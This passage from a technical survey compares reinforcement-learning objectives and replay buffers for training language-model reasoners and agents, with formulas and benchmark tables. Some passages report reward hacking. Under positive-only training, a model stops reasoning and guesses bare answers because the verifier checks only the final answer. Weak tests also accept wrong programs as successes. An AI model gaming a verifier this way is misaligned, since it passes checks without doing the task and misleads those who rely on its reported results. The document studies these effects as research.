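The size of the difference is surprising because PSR and NSR have almost the same objective. PSR maximises the total probability of correct outputs, $p$, while NSR minimises the total probability of wrong outputs, $1-p$. With unlimited fresh samples, their gradients would be identical, so the difference must come from how training estimates and applies those gradients, with a few rollouts per prompt and several updates per batch.

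Suppose the policy is choosing its next token in the train problem. Tokens A and B start two routes that both lead to 60, and C leads to a mistake. Reinforcing a sampled token changes the scores as in the POPO example, and penalising it reverses each change. With a step of size 1:

| Token | Before | After reinforcing A | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
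| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| C (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Reinforcing A takes most of the added probability from B, the other correct route. Penalising C raises the scores of both A and B. B's probability still falls, because A's score rises more, but it falls much less than when A is reinforced.

If the batch contained A and B exactly in proportion to their probabilities, PSR and NSR would both, on average, raise A's score by 0.06 and B's by 0.03 and lower C's by 0.09. Eight rollouts rarely match those proportions, and a rare route is usually missing.

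Zhu and colleagues point to two more properties of NSR. It barely changes tokens the policy is almost certain of, so penalising a wrong answer does little damage to the policy's grammar. It also stops updating once the policy no longer makes the mistake, whereas PSR keeps updating on prompts the policy already solves, as VAPO's likelihood term does.

### Keeping a tenth of the positive signal

*Weighted-REINFORCE* keeps the full penalty for wrong answers and a small reward for correct ones:

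$$L=\lambda L_{\mathrm{PSR}}+L_{\mathrm{NSR}},\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

It matched the best pass@1 on MATH and kept nearly all of the starting model's pass@256. On AIME 2025, it had or tied for the best score at all but one of the attempt counts tested.

VAPO's $\mu$ is also 0.1, but it increases the relative weight on correct answers, which Weighted-REINFORCE reduces. With rewards of 1 and −1, a plain self-imitation bonus changes the ratio of weight on correct answers to weight on wrong ones from 1:1 to 1.1:1, while Weighted-REINFORCE changes it to 0.1:1. Because the bonus makes such a small change, PSR's loss of diversity greatly exaggerates the loss to expect from it. The change may be much larger early in VAPO's training, when correct rollouts are rare and VAPO's averaging gives each one extra weight.

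### Other models need both halves

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split on three models and compared it with DAPO, which uses both kinds of rollout. ("Sample polarity" means whether a rollout is correct.) The effects on entropy were the same as before, and PSR also shortened the outputs while NSR lengthened them. But NSR kept up with DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had used. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on only correct or only wrong rollouts made reasoning worse.

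PSR and NSR failed in different ways on Qwen3-8B-Base. Under PSR, outputs grew shorter until the model gave only a final answer, with no reasoning. The verifier checks only the answer, so a lucky guess earns full reward and PSR reinforces guessing. This is evidence against the belief in *Klear-Reasoner* that a likelihood loss on correct outputs discourages reward hacking, though such a loss may behave differently as a small term added to a full reinforcement learning loss. Under NSR, the model drifted into garbled text in several languages. Tang and colleagues explain that constantly lowering the probability of likely tokens eventually makes irrelevant ones more common.

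Penalties can also harm correct answers more directly. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, derives a condition under which one update lowers the probability of every sampled rollout, including the correct ones. The condition holds when the gradients of the wrong rollouts are larger than those of the correct ones and point in nearly the same direction. Some positive signal would help counter this.

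To look for new solutions, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the distilled model's reasoning on 60 AIME problems before and after training. After 100 steps, 38.3% of the reasoning followed a new path under NSR, 20.0% under DAPO and 10.0% under PSR. They also multiplied the advantages of correct or wrong rollouts by factors from 0.2 to 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only the ratio between the two mattered much, and validation accuracy was best when correct rollouts had half the weight of wrong ones, whereas a self-imitation term increases the relative weight of correct rollouts.

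Positive reinforcement does not always narrow the policy. When Tang and colleagues gave extra weight to the least likely tokens in correct rollouts, entropy rose, while extra weight on the most likely tokens made it fall faster. Their method, A3PO, boosts unlikely tokens in correct rollouts and likely tokens in wrong ones, and phases out both boosts during training. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 40.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for DAPO and 37.4% for Weighted-REINFORCE. On Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the boost for unlikely tokens in correct rollouts lowered the average over three mathematics tests from 53.2% to 50.8%. The usual self-imitation term does not favor unlikely tokens.

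### Why entropy rises or falls

A formula explains why the same reinforcement can raise or lower entropy. For a small update at one token position,

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

where $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in token $v$'s score. The covariance is positive when likely tokens gain score relative to unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by the change in the output distribution, $\Delta z$ is the learning rate times the advantage. The covariance is then between log-probability and advantage.

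In the example above, A and B are correct, so the success rate is 0.9 and the advantages of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. They average zero, so the covariance is simply the average product:

$$0.6(-0.51)(0.1)+0.3(-1.20)(0.1)+0.1(-2.30)(-0.9)\approx 0.14$$

The covariance is positive, so entropy falls. If instead A is wrong and B and C are correct, the advantages become −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the covariance is about −0.23, and entropy rises. Learning therefore raises entropy where the policy's most likely choice is wrong and lowers it where that choice is right. As a model improves, its most likely choice is right more often, so some loss of entropy is a normal result of learning.

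*No Free Lunch* (2025) uses the relation to analyse an extreme case, in which the reward is the model's own average log-probability. Likely outputs then receive higher rewards by definition, and every update lowers entropy. A self-imitation term is less extreme because it rewards outputs for being correct, but most of the correct outputs it reinforces already have high probability under the policy.

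Experiments give mixed results on how well the formula works. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, applied it to the measured score changes between neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs, and it gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* used advantages in place of the score changes and found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. AdamW rescales each weight's step, so the scores do not move in proportion to the advantages. The formula is therefore reliable for explaining an entropy change that has already happened, but less reliable for predicting one from the rewards.

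### Holding back tokens with positive advantages

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also tested its claim that positive advantages drive the collapse, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on only some of the tokens. The paper's remedy, *positive-advantage reweighting*, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the version that adjusts $\lambda$ based on entropy, $\lambda$ starts at 0, rises by 0.05 after each step where entropy is at least 0.2, and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. All trained versions except the last made four updates per batch.

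| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 68.4 | not given |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 0.02 |
| No negative advantages | 42.3 | 67.7 | 0.01 |
| No positive advantages | 42.7 | 73.5 | 0.88 |
| Reweighting guided by entropy | 45.7 | 73.2 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1 | 74.4 | 0.12 |

Dropping either kind of token lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. Without negative advantages, pass@64 ended slightly below the starting model's, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found for PSR.

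Reweighting gained 0.7 points of accuracy and 1.9 points of pass@64 over GRPO with the same number of updates. Making only one update per batch, without reweighting, raised pass@64 more but lowered accuracy by about a point. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reweighting raised average accuracy from 21.4% to 21.6%, while a single update per batch reached 26.0%, although with a lower pass@64. How often the trainer reuses a batch may matter as much as the balance between correct and wrong answers. This is another reason to worry about VAPO's unclipped likelihood term.

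The reweighting schedule starts without any positive signal, although RAFT++'s early lead suggested using it from the start. Another version used no positive advantages in the first half of training and still averaged 44.9%. Learning quickly at the start may not matter much if the goal is a high final score.

### How easy problems crowd out hard ones

Training on one problem also changes a model's answers to others. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured this using solutions the starting model had written to the training problems. As GRPO-style training went on, each update tended to make the correct solutions less likely, an effect they call *negative interference*. In one run, pass@1 averaged over four benchmarks kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps.

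The losses occurred mainly on problems where the model was unlikely to produce the correct answer to begin with. Problems that the model often solves supply most of the correct rollouts, so they determine most of the update. If that update makes a hard problem's solution less likely as a side effect, training has fewer chances to reinforce it. Nguyen and colleagues call this result *winner-take-all*.

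Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. Prose was initially more accurate on the training problems, and during training the model gradually stopped using code for any problem. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, and accuracy fell on the problems that had suited code.

Clipping did not prevent this because it limits changes only for the tokens in the training batch. The size of the changes beyond the clipping limits stayed stable on that batch but kept growing on the starting model's solutions.

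Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems that the policy gets wrong when it always picks the most likely token. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with a supervised loss on text sampled from the starting model, which, unlike that penalty, heavily penalises dropped routes. On Minerva with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 29.4 | 60.7 |
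| SELF | 30.4 | 71.7 |

SELF usually beat GRPO by a clear margin when given many attempts, and scored close to it on the first attempt. SELF combines two changes, so we can't tell from these scores how much the supervised loss contributed. VAPO's term differs from SELF in both respects, because it uses text from the current policy and gives the most total weight to prompts that the policy already solves. It could therefore plausibly lead to winner-take-all, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test such a term.

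### When a pass proves less than a failure

All these experiments take the label "correct" at face value. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, argue that it is often the less trustworthy label. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes two or three tests may still be wrong. They measured how often outputs from Qwen3-4B that passed a cheap check were in fact incorrect:

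| Benchmark | Check | Accepted outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | public tests | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | public tests | 24.0% |
| TACO | public tests | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic | format and permitted values | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench | the same model looking for errors | 46.3% |

Every rejection by the tests and format checks was correct, as were 95.8% of the model's rejections. With checks like these, any loss on accepted outputs trains the policy partly on false successes, and a self-imitation term would increase that training.

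Their method, NOPO, updates only on rejected rollouts, so it needs another way to keep the policy from drifting into nonsense. One safeguard compares the current policy with the frozen starting model. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of a rejected output under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model. The strength of the push against that output is

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \beta=0.1$$

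The push is 1 at the start, when the two models agree. If a 1,000-token answer has lost 0.02 of log-probability per token, $\Delta$ is −20 and the push has fallen to 0.24. Training therefore does little to move the policy further away from a mistake that it has mostly stopped making.

The other safeguard multiplies the update by the share of the prompt's rollouts that passed. If four of sixteen pass, each of the twelve rejected rollouts gets a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is zero and the prompt has no effect. Penalizing those rollouts would make them less likely without any evidence that the policy had a better alternative. Accepted rollouts count toward the share, but the policy is never trained to imitate them.

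Qwen3-4B shows a clear trade-off on the two programming benchmarks with the most reliable tests. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@512, scored with the full test suites.

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 / 51.1 | 26.0 / 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 / 48.5 | 29.4 / 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 / 63.6 | 26.2 / 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 / 67.0 | 25.3 / 50.9 |

NOPO solved many more problems than GRPO when given hundreds of attempts, but GRPO scored ten points higher on the first attempt at CodeContests. The models were tested on the same problems they trained on, though with only the public tests as feedback during training, so transfer to other benchmarks is the fairer comparison. After training on CodeContests, NOPO reached a pass@16 of 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, against 32.6% for GRPO and 34.4% for the starting model.

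On CodeContests, training with NOPO also reduced the share of accepted programs that were incorrect from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it. Weighted-REINFORCE reduced the share too, so giving correct samples a small weight did not undo the benefit of concentrating on failures.

The safeguards reduce drift but do not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues warn that long training on mostly negative updates can make entropy grow out of control. They stopped every run at 150 steps or fewer, and for these methods they evaluated the last checkpoint before entropy diverged. NOPO also needs a verifier that catches most errors. On OlympiadBench, the verifier model caught only about a tenth of errors, and NOPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 0.9 points with Qwen3-4B and disappeared with Qwen3-8B.

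### When low entropy does no harm

VAPO scored well despite its low entropy late in training, and other results suggest that low entropy can be harmless, up to a point. In the reweighting experiments, plain GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.02 and was slightly more accurate than DAPO, which ended at 0.48. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, which was not used in training, was usually higher when entropy was lower.

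Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found no consistent link between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, reduced entropy almost to zero early on, but the 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 36.0% to 71.0% on MATH-500, close to GRPO's 71.8%. Its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6%, compared with a fall to 93.0% under GRPO. Protecting entropy did not guarantee stability either. A run with Clip-Cov, which blocks the updates expected to reduce entropy most, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its outputs grew to the length limit.

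They explain the weak link by separating the uncertainty that training removes. If $R$ records whether output $Y$ passes, and $p$ is the success rate, then

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p\,H(Y\mid R=1)+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0)$$

The right-hand side adds uncertainty about whether the output passes, variety among correct outputs, and variety among wrong ones. Treating the three tokens from the earlier example as complete outputs gives:

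| Part of the entropy | Before | After reinforcing A | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Variety among correct outputs | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Penalising C lowers total entropy more, but almost all of that drop comes from making fewer mistakes. If a training log recorded only total entropy, the less harmful update would look worse.

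To measure the harmful part directly, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two strategies with shares of 75% and 25% count as 1.75 strategies, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.38, so a policy that moves from the first split to the second retains 79% of its effective number. Every method with usable results lost some variety, retaining between 84% and almost 100%. Methods that retained more also tended to have a higher pass@64, but this pattern is only suggestive because there was one run per method and at most six methods per model size.

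If a user will see one answer, pass@1 or average accuracy is the right measure, and a narrower policy may be worth having. Pass@k is more useful when a program can test many candidates and keep one that works, as in competitive programming or formal proof. Pass@k needs more caution when the answer is a short number. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 attempts can include a lucky guess. During training, pass@k with k equal to the number of rollouts per prompt shows how many problems can still produce a success to learn from. Entropy takes little compute to record at every step and is useful as a warning, but a fall in entropy should lead to checking held-out accuracy and the variety among correct solutions before changing the training recipe.

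## SPEAR and the reuse of stored successes in agent training

A replay buffer keeps correct solutions that the policy no longer produces, so later updates can still reinforce them. Buffers appeal most to researchers who train agents, which are models that act over many turns by calling tools or moving through a simulated environment. An agent may take dozens of actions before the verifier checks the outcome, so each success takes a lot of computation, and small models rarely succeed at first.

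### What an older policy adds

With fresh rollouts, the self-imitation term works on average like a bonus for correctness. Stored rollouts act like samples from a fixed policy, so the loss pulls the current policy towards the older policy's successes, in the proportions the older policy produced them. In the train problem, suppose the older policy used the first route 6% of the time and the second 2%, so the buffer holds three successes by the first route for every one by the second. The current policy uses the first route 90% of the time and the second 0.1%. The table shows how the loss changes each outcome's score, averaged over the successes it trains on.

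| Outcome | Current probability | Push from fresh successes | Push from stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 90% | +0.099 | −0.150 |
| Second route | 0.1% | +0.0001 | +0.249 |
| Wrong answer | 9.9% | −0.099 | −0.099 |

Both versions discourage wrong answers equally, but only the stored successes bring back the second route. A buffer can therefore preserve earlier behaviour where fresh successes cannot. However, it reinforces routes that were worth abandoning, such as clumsy methods or lucky guesses, just as strongly. If the reward includes running time, old timings may also not be comparable with new ones.

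### How SPEAR fills and empties its buffer

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) introduced SPEAR, which adapts the 2018 game-playing algorithm to language-model agents. SPEAR runs ordinary GRPO and stores every rollout with a positive advantage in a buffer that holds 2,048 rollouts. When the buffer fills, about every two or three training steps, SPEAR makes one combined update on new and stored rollouts, then empties the buffer. Stored rollouts are never more than a few steps old, so SPEAR cannot restore a solution that the policy lost fifty steps ago.

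A stored advantage goes out of date as the policy improves, because a result that was once well above average becomes ordinary. Recomputing it properly would require a new group of rollouts for the same prompt. SPEAR uses a cheaper estimate:

$$\tilde A=R-P_{50}$$

$R$ is the stored rollout's reward, and $P_{50}$ is the median of the average rewards of recent groups. A rollout earns 1 for success or −1 for failure, plus some smaller rewards. Without the smaller rewards, a stored success has a weight of 1.5 when the typical group solves a quarter of its attempts, and 0.5 when it solves three quarters. SPEAR drops any rollout whose new advantage is not positive.

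The median covers all prompts, so successes on easy and hard prompts get the same weight. Easy prompts also supply more successes, since a prompt solved in seven of eight rollouts adds seven rollouts to the buffer and a prompt solved once adds one. Prompts that the policy always solves add nothing because all their advantages are zero, which avoids one of the problems with VAPO's term.

The buffer can also hold failed attempts. Early in training, SPEAR adds 0.1 to the reward for each valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1, so if every attempt at a problem fails, the one with the most tool calls may still score above its group's average and enter the buffer. The median filter removes it only once typical rewards have risen. Qin and colleagues consider it an advantage that rollouts with negative rewards can contribute, but this means SPEAR imitates better-than-average behaviour, which is a looser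 standard than verified success.

### Exploration first, imitation later

The weight on the self-imitation term, $\gamma$, rises from 0 to 1 along a cosine curve. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the rise takes 200 steps, with $\gamma$ at about 0.15 after 50 steps and 0.5 after 100. In the mathematics runs, it reaches 1 only at step 300, the end of training. Meanwhile, the reward for tool calls fades to zero over 200 steps. Without that reward, a 32-billion-parameter model produced so many coding errors that it stopped writing code and reasoned in plain text. When the reward stayed constant, the model made so many tool calls that it ran out of room for its answer.

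SPEAR limits how far the policy can move towards stored rollouts. It clips the self-imitation loss as PPO does, with DAPO's higher upper limit. Following the idea behind Clip-Cov, it also randomly selects up to 2% of a rollout's tokens, from those whose reinforcement would reduce entropy most, and leaves them out of the loss.

The RAFT++ results suggested the opposite schedule, since training on successes helped early and hurt later. The tasks may explain the difference. A mathematics model without tools can already write solutions when training starts, and its entropy tends to fall during training. An agent first has to learn to use its tools, and unfamiliar tool outputs can keep its entropy high or raise it. Qin and colleagues want imitation late in training partly to reduce that uncertainty.

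On the 32-billion-parameter model with a code interpreter, plain replay from the start caused entropy to collapse, and the model never began using tools frequently. SPEAR avoided both problems. The plain-replay run lacked both the schedule and the token filter, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Qin and colleagues also varied the settings separately on WebShop and report that a short warm-up led the agent to overfit its first solutions, while a very large buffer hurt because its contents were too old and updates from it were too infrequent.

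### Gains with and without the extra reward

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated store and buys a product that fits a description. For mathematics, the agent could run code and had up to 32,000 tokens of context. The table gives success rates for the agent tasks and average accuracy over 30 attempts per problem for the AIME exams.

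| Base model and test | Baseline | With self-imitation | With self-imitation and tool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
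| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.5 |

The baseline is GRPO for the agent tasks and Dr.BoT, a tuned version of GRPO, for mathematics. Dr.BoT uses Clip-Higher, drops the KL penalty and discards the groups whose rewards vary least.

Self-imitation alone added 17 points on WebShop with both models, far more than any likelihood term has added in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 90.6 on ALFWorld is doubtful, because the paper lists the same overall score, and the same scores on all six types of chore, for the smaller model trained with another algorithm. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

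In all four mathematics settings that Qin and colleagues tested, self-imitation alone slightly lowered the AIME 2024 score and raised the AIME 2025 score. Averaged over both exams, it raised scores by one point, while full SPEAR raised them by 3.6 points. They did not test the tool reward without self-imitation, so the tool reward may account for most of SPEAR's gain in mathematics.

SPEAR also helped stronger baselines less. Adding full SPEAR to Dr.BoT improved the 7-billion-parameter model from 92.4% to 93.8% on ALFWorld and from 80.5% to 84.8% on WebShop. Some of the improvement a buffer brings to plain GRPO can therefore be achieved without one. The gains were larger for a vision model playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where SPEAR raised success from 67.1% to 86.7% when added to GRPO and from 76.0% to 85.4% when added to Dr.BoT. In theory, SPEAR adds only 10% to 25% more computation,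 because generating rollouts takes most of the time.

### Other buffers

Emptying the buffer every few steps keeps its contents recent but throws away successes that might have been useful later. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps solutions to mathematics problems for much longer, and *RLEP* (2025) collects them in an earlier training run. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on science questions and tool use, and *Active-GRPO* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains on molecular design. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly stored rollouts become harmful.

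| Method | What it stores | When it discards it | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | Rollouts that beat their group's average | After one combined update | Clipped policy-gradient loss |
| ExGRPO | Correct rollouts for partly solved prompts | When every fresh rollout for the prompt succeeds | One joins seven fresh rollouts |
| RLEP | Correct rollouts from an already trained policy | Pool built before replay starts | Several join each fresh group |
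| DRIFT | Up to three correct rollouts per prompt | When new successes replace them | Hints for a teacher copy of the model |
| Active-GRPO | Molecules that beat the dataset's reference | Lowest reward first, when full | Target of an NLL loss |
| Yoo and colleagues | Correct and wrong rollouts from mixed groups | After ten steps | Added to the fresh batch |

### How old is too old

Yoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 200 steps with different limits on the age of stored rollouts, and tested it on MATH-500 and four recent competition exams. With a limit of ten steps, average accuracy was 16.6% and pass@k was 32.4% (with $k$ of 8 or 16, depending on the test). With a limit of 60 steps, these fell to 15.3% and 26.7%, both below GRPO without replay. A limit of one step left accuracy almost unchanged but lowered pass@k to 29.6%. They ran each setting only once, though the losses at 60 steps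 are larger than the usual differences between their runs.

Stored rollouts also lowered performance when they displaced fresh ones. Yoo and colleagues compared two batches of the same size with Qwen3-4B. One kept all the fresh rollouts and added half as many stored ones, and it reached a pass@k of 51.0%. The other drew everything from a single pool of fresh and stored rollouts and reached 39.1%, below the 40.9% for GRPO. Zhan and colleagues got their best results when half of each batch came from prompts with a stored solution. When three quarters did, performance fell below that of training without replay.

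ExGRPO improved on its baseline without an age limit, and its selection rule may avoid the worst of the staleness. When the buffer holds several solutions for a prompt, ExGRPO replays the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the current policy. Solutions that no longer resemble what the policy writes are unlikely to be chosen when there is an alternative. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid the mismatch with the current policy altogether by reusing individual actions at critical decisions instead of whole solutions.

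Replay in *RLEP* pulls the model in the opposite direction, from a weaker policy towards a stronger one, because the replayed solutions come from a policy that has already been through reinforcement learning. This fits the replay experiments by Sheng and colleagues, where the order of the batches determined whether the model improved.

### How hard to pull

A fixed $\mu$ gives every stored success the same weight. ExGRPO instead puts one stored success in a group with seven fresh rollouts and computes the advantages over all eight. If $s$ of the fresh rollouts succeed, the stored success has an advantage of $(7-s)/8$, since ExGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage ranges from 0.875 when all the fresh rollouts fail to zero when they all succeed. The stored success therefore has the most influence when the policy has lost the ability to solve the problem, as in the 2018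 algorithm. It also provides a gradient on prompts where fresh rollouts alone would give none, as long as the policy has solved them at least once.

The probability ratio matters too. Call it $w$, measured here against the policy that wrote the stored rollout. PPO's push on a token with a positive advantage is proportional to $w$ up to the clipping limit. ExGRPO replaces $w$ with $w/(w+0.1)$, which gives a push proportional to $0.1w/(w+0.1)^2$. For an advantage of 1:

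| Token's probability since storage | Plain NLL | PPO ratio with clipping | ExGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by half | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Down to a half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Down to a tenth | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Down to a hundredth | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

PPO's ratio is poor at keeping the policy close to stored successes because it gives the least weight to the tokens that the policy has moved furthest from. Plain NLL weights all tokens equally, including those that have already become more likely. ExGRPO gives the most weight to tokens that have lost most of their probability, but almost none to tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero. Its weight is at most a quarter of what a token in a fresh rollout with the same advantage would get.

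With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ExGRPO raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3%, and on three tests of other subjects from 56.4% to 58.3%. Across five models, the average gains were 3.5 points in mathematics and 7.6 points in other subjects. These averages partly reflect a failed baseline, because they include Llama-3.1-8B, on which ordinary training collapsed. That model rarely earned a reward, and its entropy eventually exploded without replay. With replay, it kept learning from its few early successes.

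One of the paper's checks suggests caution about the gain on a single model. ExGRPO groups prompts by success rate and slightly favours the middle of the range. The groups with one success in eight get 93% as much weight as those with four. A variant that raised this to 97% scored 46.2% instead of 48.3%. Such a small change in sampling is unlikely to lower the score by two points, so scores may vary by about that much between runs.

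Yoo and colleagues use the size of the advantage to decide which rollouts to replay, instead of how strongly each rollout updates the model. In a group of eight rollouts, a lone success has seven times the advantage of a success in a group with seven successes, and their buffer draws it about 2.6 times as often. The buffer also favours rare failures on easy prompts. With Qwen3-1.7B, this sampling gave a pass@k of 32.4%, against 29.0% when the buffer drew rollouts at random. Over three runs at each size, the full method improved average accuracy over GRPO by 0.6 points at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and by 1.7 points at 4 billion. A single run at 8 billion showed no gain.

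### Stored successes as hints

When an attempt fails, DRIFT uses the same model as a teacher, giving it the prompt together with a correct solution. That solution normally comes from the same group of rollouts, and DRIFT takes one from the buffer only when the whole group has failed. At each position in the failed attempt, training moves the ordinary policy's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The policy can therefore learn from a stored solution without being trained to reproduce it.

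Correct attempts go to GRPO, with less weight if the prompt is very easy or very hard. Luo and colleagues base this routing on the probability that a group's rewards are all the same, which is $p^n+(1-p)^n$ for $n$ attempts at a success rate $p$. With eight attempts, this probability is 43% for a prompt solved a tenth of the time but under 1% for one solved half the time. A running average of each prompt's success rate keeps the routing from depending on one lucky batch. Training begins with a warm-up stage that uses only the teacher.

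They tested Qwen3-8B on four sciences and on turning requests into correct tool calls, averaging 16 attempts per question:

| Version | Average of five tests | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.0 | 67.7 |
| Teacher method without DRIFT's changes | 72.0 | 67.7 |
| DRIFT | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| DRIFT without the buffer | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DRIFT without difficulty routing | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| DRIFT without the warm-up | 71.7 | 72.4 |

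Removing the buffer lowered the average score by 4.6 points, with drops of 9.5 in biology and 2.1 in chemistry. Progress on tool use also became unstable between steps 100 and 200, when many groups still had no success. The buffer probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain because scores here depend a lot on the training setup. Published results for GRPO in the same setting average 70.0, seven points above the team's own reproduction.

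### Replacing the reference

Active-GRPO is the closest of these methods to a true self-imitation term with a buffer. The model receives a molecule and an instruction, such as increasing its solubility, and must propose a similar molecule with the desired change. An earlier method, RePO, adds an NLL loss on a reference molecule from the dataset, applied only to the final answer and not to the reasoning. Active-GRPO starts from the same references, but when the policy finds a valid molecule that scores clearly better and is similar enough to the original, that molecule can become the new target.

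The weight of the loss depends on how the policy's best current attempts, with reward $v_{\mathrm{top}}$, compare with the dataset's reference, with reward $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\sigma\big(-\alpha(v_{\mathrm{top}}-v_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight changes. As the policy overtakes the reference, imitation weakens. If the policy later gets worse, imitation strengthens again, and the target is now the best molecule the policy has found. This anchors the policy to known good behaviour, but only for the answer.

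Liu and colleagues measured success rate multiplied by similarity to the original molecule, averaged over three properties:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.138 |
| GRPO | 0.096 |
| RePO, with fixed references | 0.167 |
| Adaptive weight only | 0.162 |
| Updated references only | 0.166 |
| Active-GRPO, with both | 0.177 |

The two changes helped only in combination. Their gain over RePO was about the size of the standard errors on the individual properties over three runs, so it is weak evidence at best. GRPO made the model worse than it was before training, and every version with an imitation loss beat it by a much larger margin. By the end of training, only 17% to 22% of examples had one of the policy's own molecules as the target, so most of the benefit of imitation came from the dataset's references.

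With fixed references, RePO also often returned the original molecule unchanged, which scores well on similarity but fails the instruction. Active-GRPO did this less often. The success rate rose from 20.2% to 22.5%, and average similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

### Early solutions and lucky ones

If replay starts too early in training, the buffer can fill with answers that are correct only by luck. Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect", in which the model repeatedly replays a correct answer with bad reasoning and then makes the same errors elsewhere. In their runs, models began habitually adding invalid code to mathematics answers. ExGRPO therefore normally starts replay only when the policy solves more than 35% of a batch. It also favors solutions to which the policy assigns high probability. This helps filter out bad reasoning, because when a larger model judged the reasoning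 behind correct answers, the valid reasoning tended to have lower entropy.

That filter favours the policy's most typical solution, which may narrow the range of solutions it produces. To preserve that range, DRIFT instead takes the highest-entropy solution among those with the best rewards during its warm-up, and later favours the shortest. Neither paper compares its rule with the other's, and the better choice may depend on whether the model is trained to copy the solution or only given it as a hint.

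Active-GRPO always imitates the molecule with the highest reward, so one solution dominates by design. This suits a task with a single score to maximise, but it makes the method vulnerable to false successes. If a flaw in the property checker inflates a molecule's score, that molecule becomes the target and will be the last to leave the buffer. SPEAR empties its buffer often, so it would remove such an example within a few steps unless the policy kept producing it.

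Replay does not have to reduce variety. With Qwen3-4B, Yoo and colleagues' method raised average accuracy from 27.8% to 29.4% and pass@k from 42.0% to 48.9% over three runs. Their buffer favors rare successes, includes failures and drops everything after ten steps, so it avoids several conditions under which training on successes has narrowed a policy.

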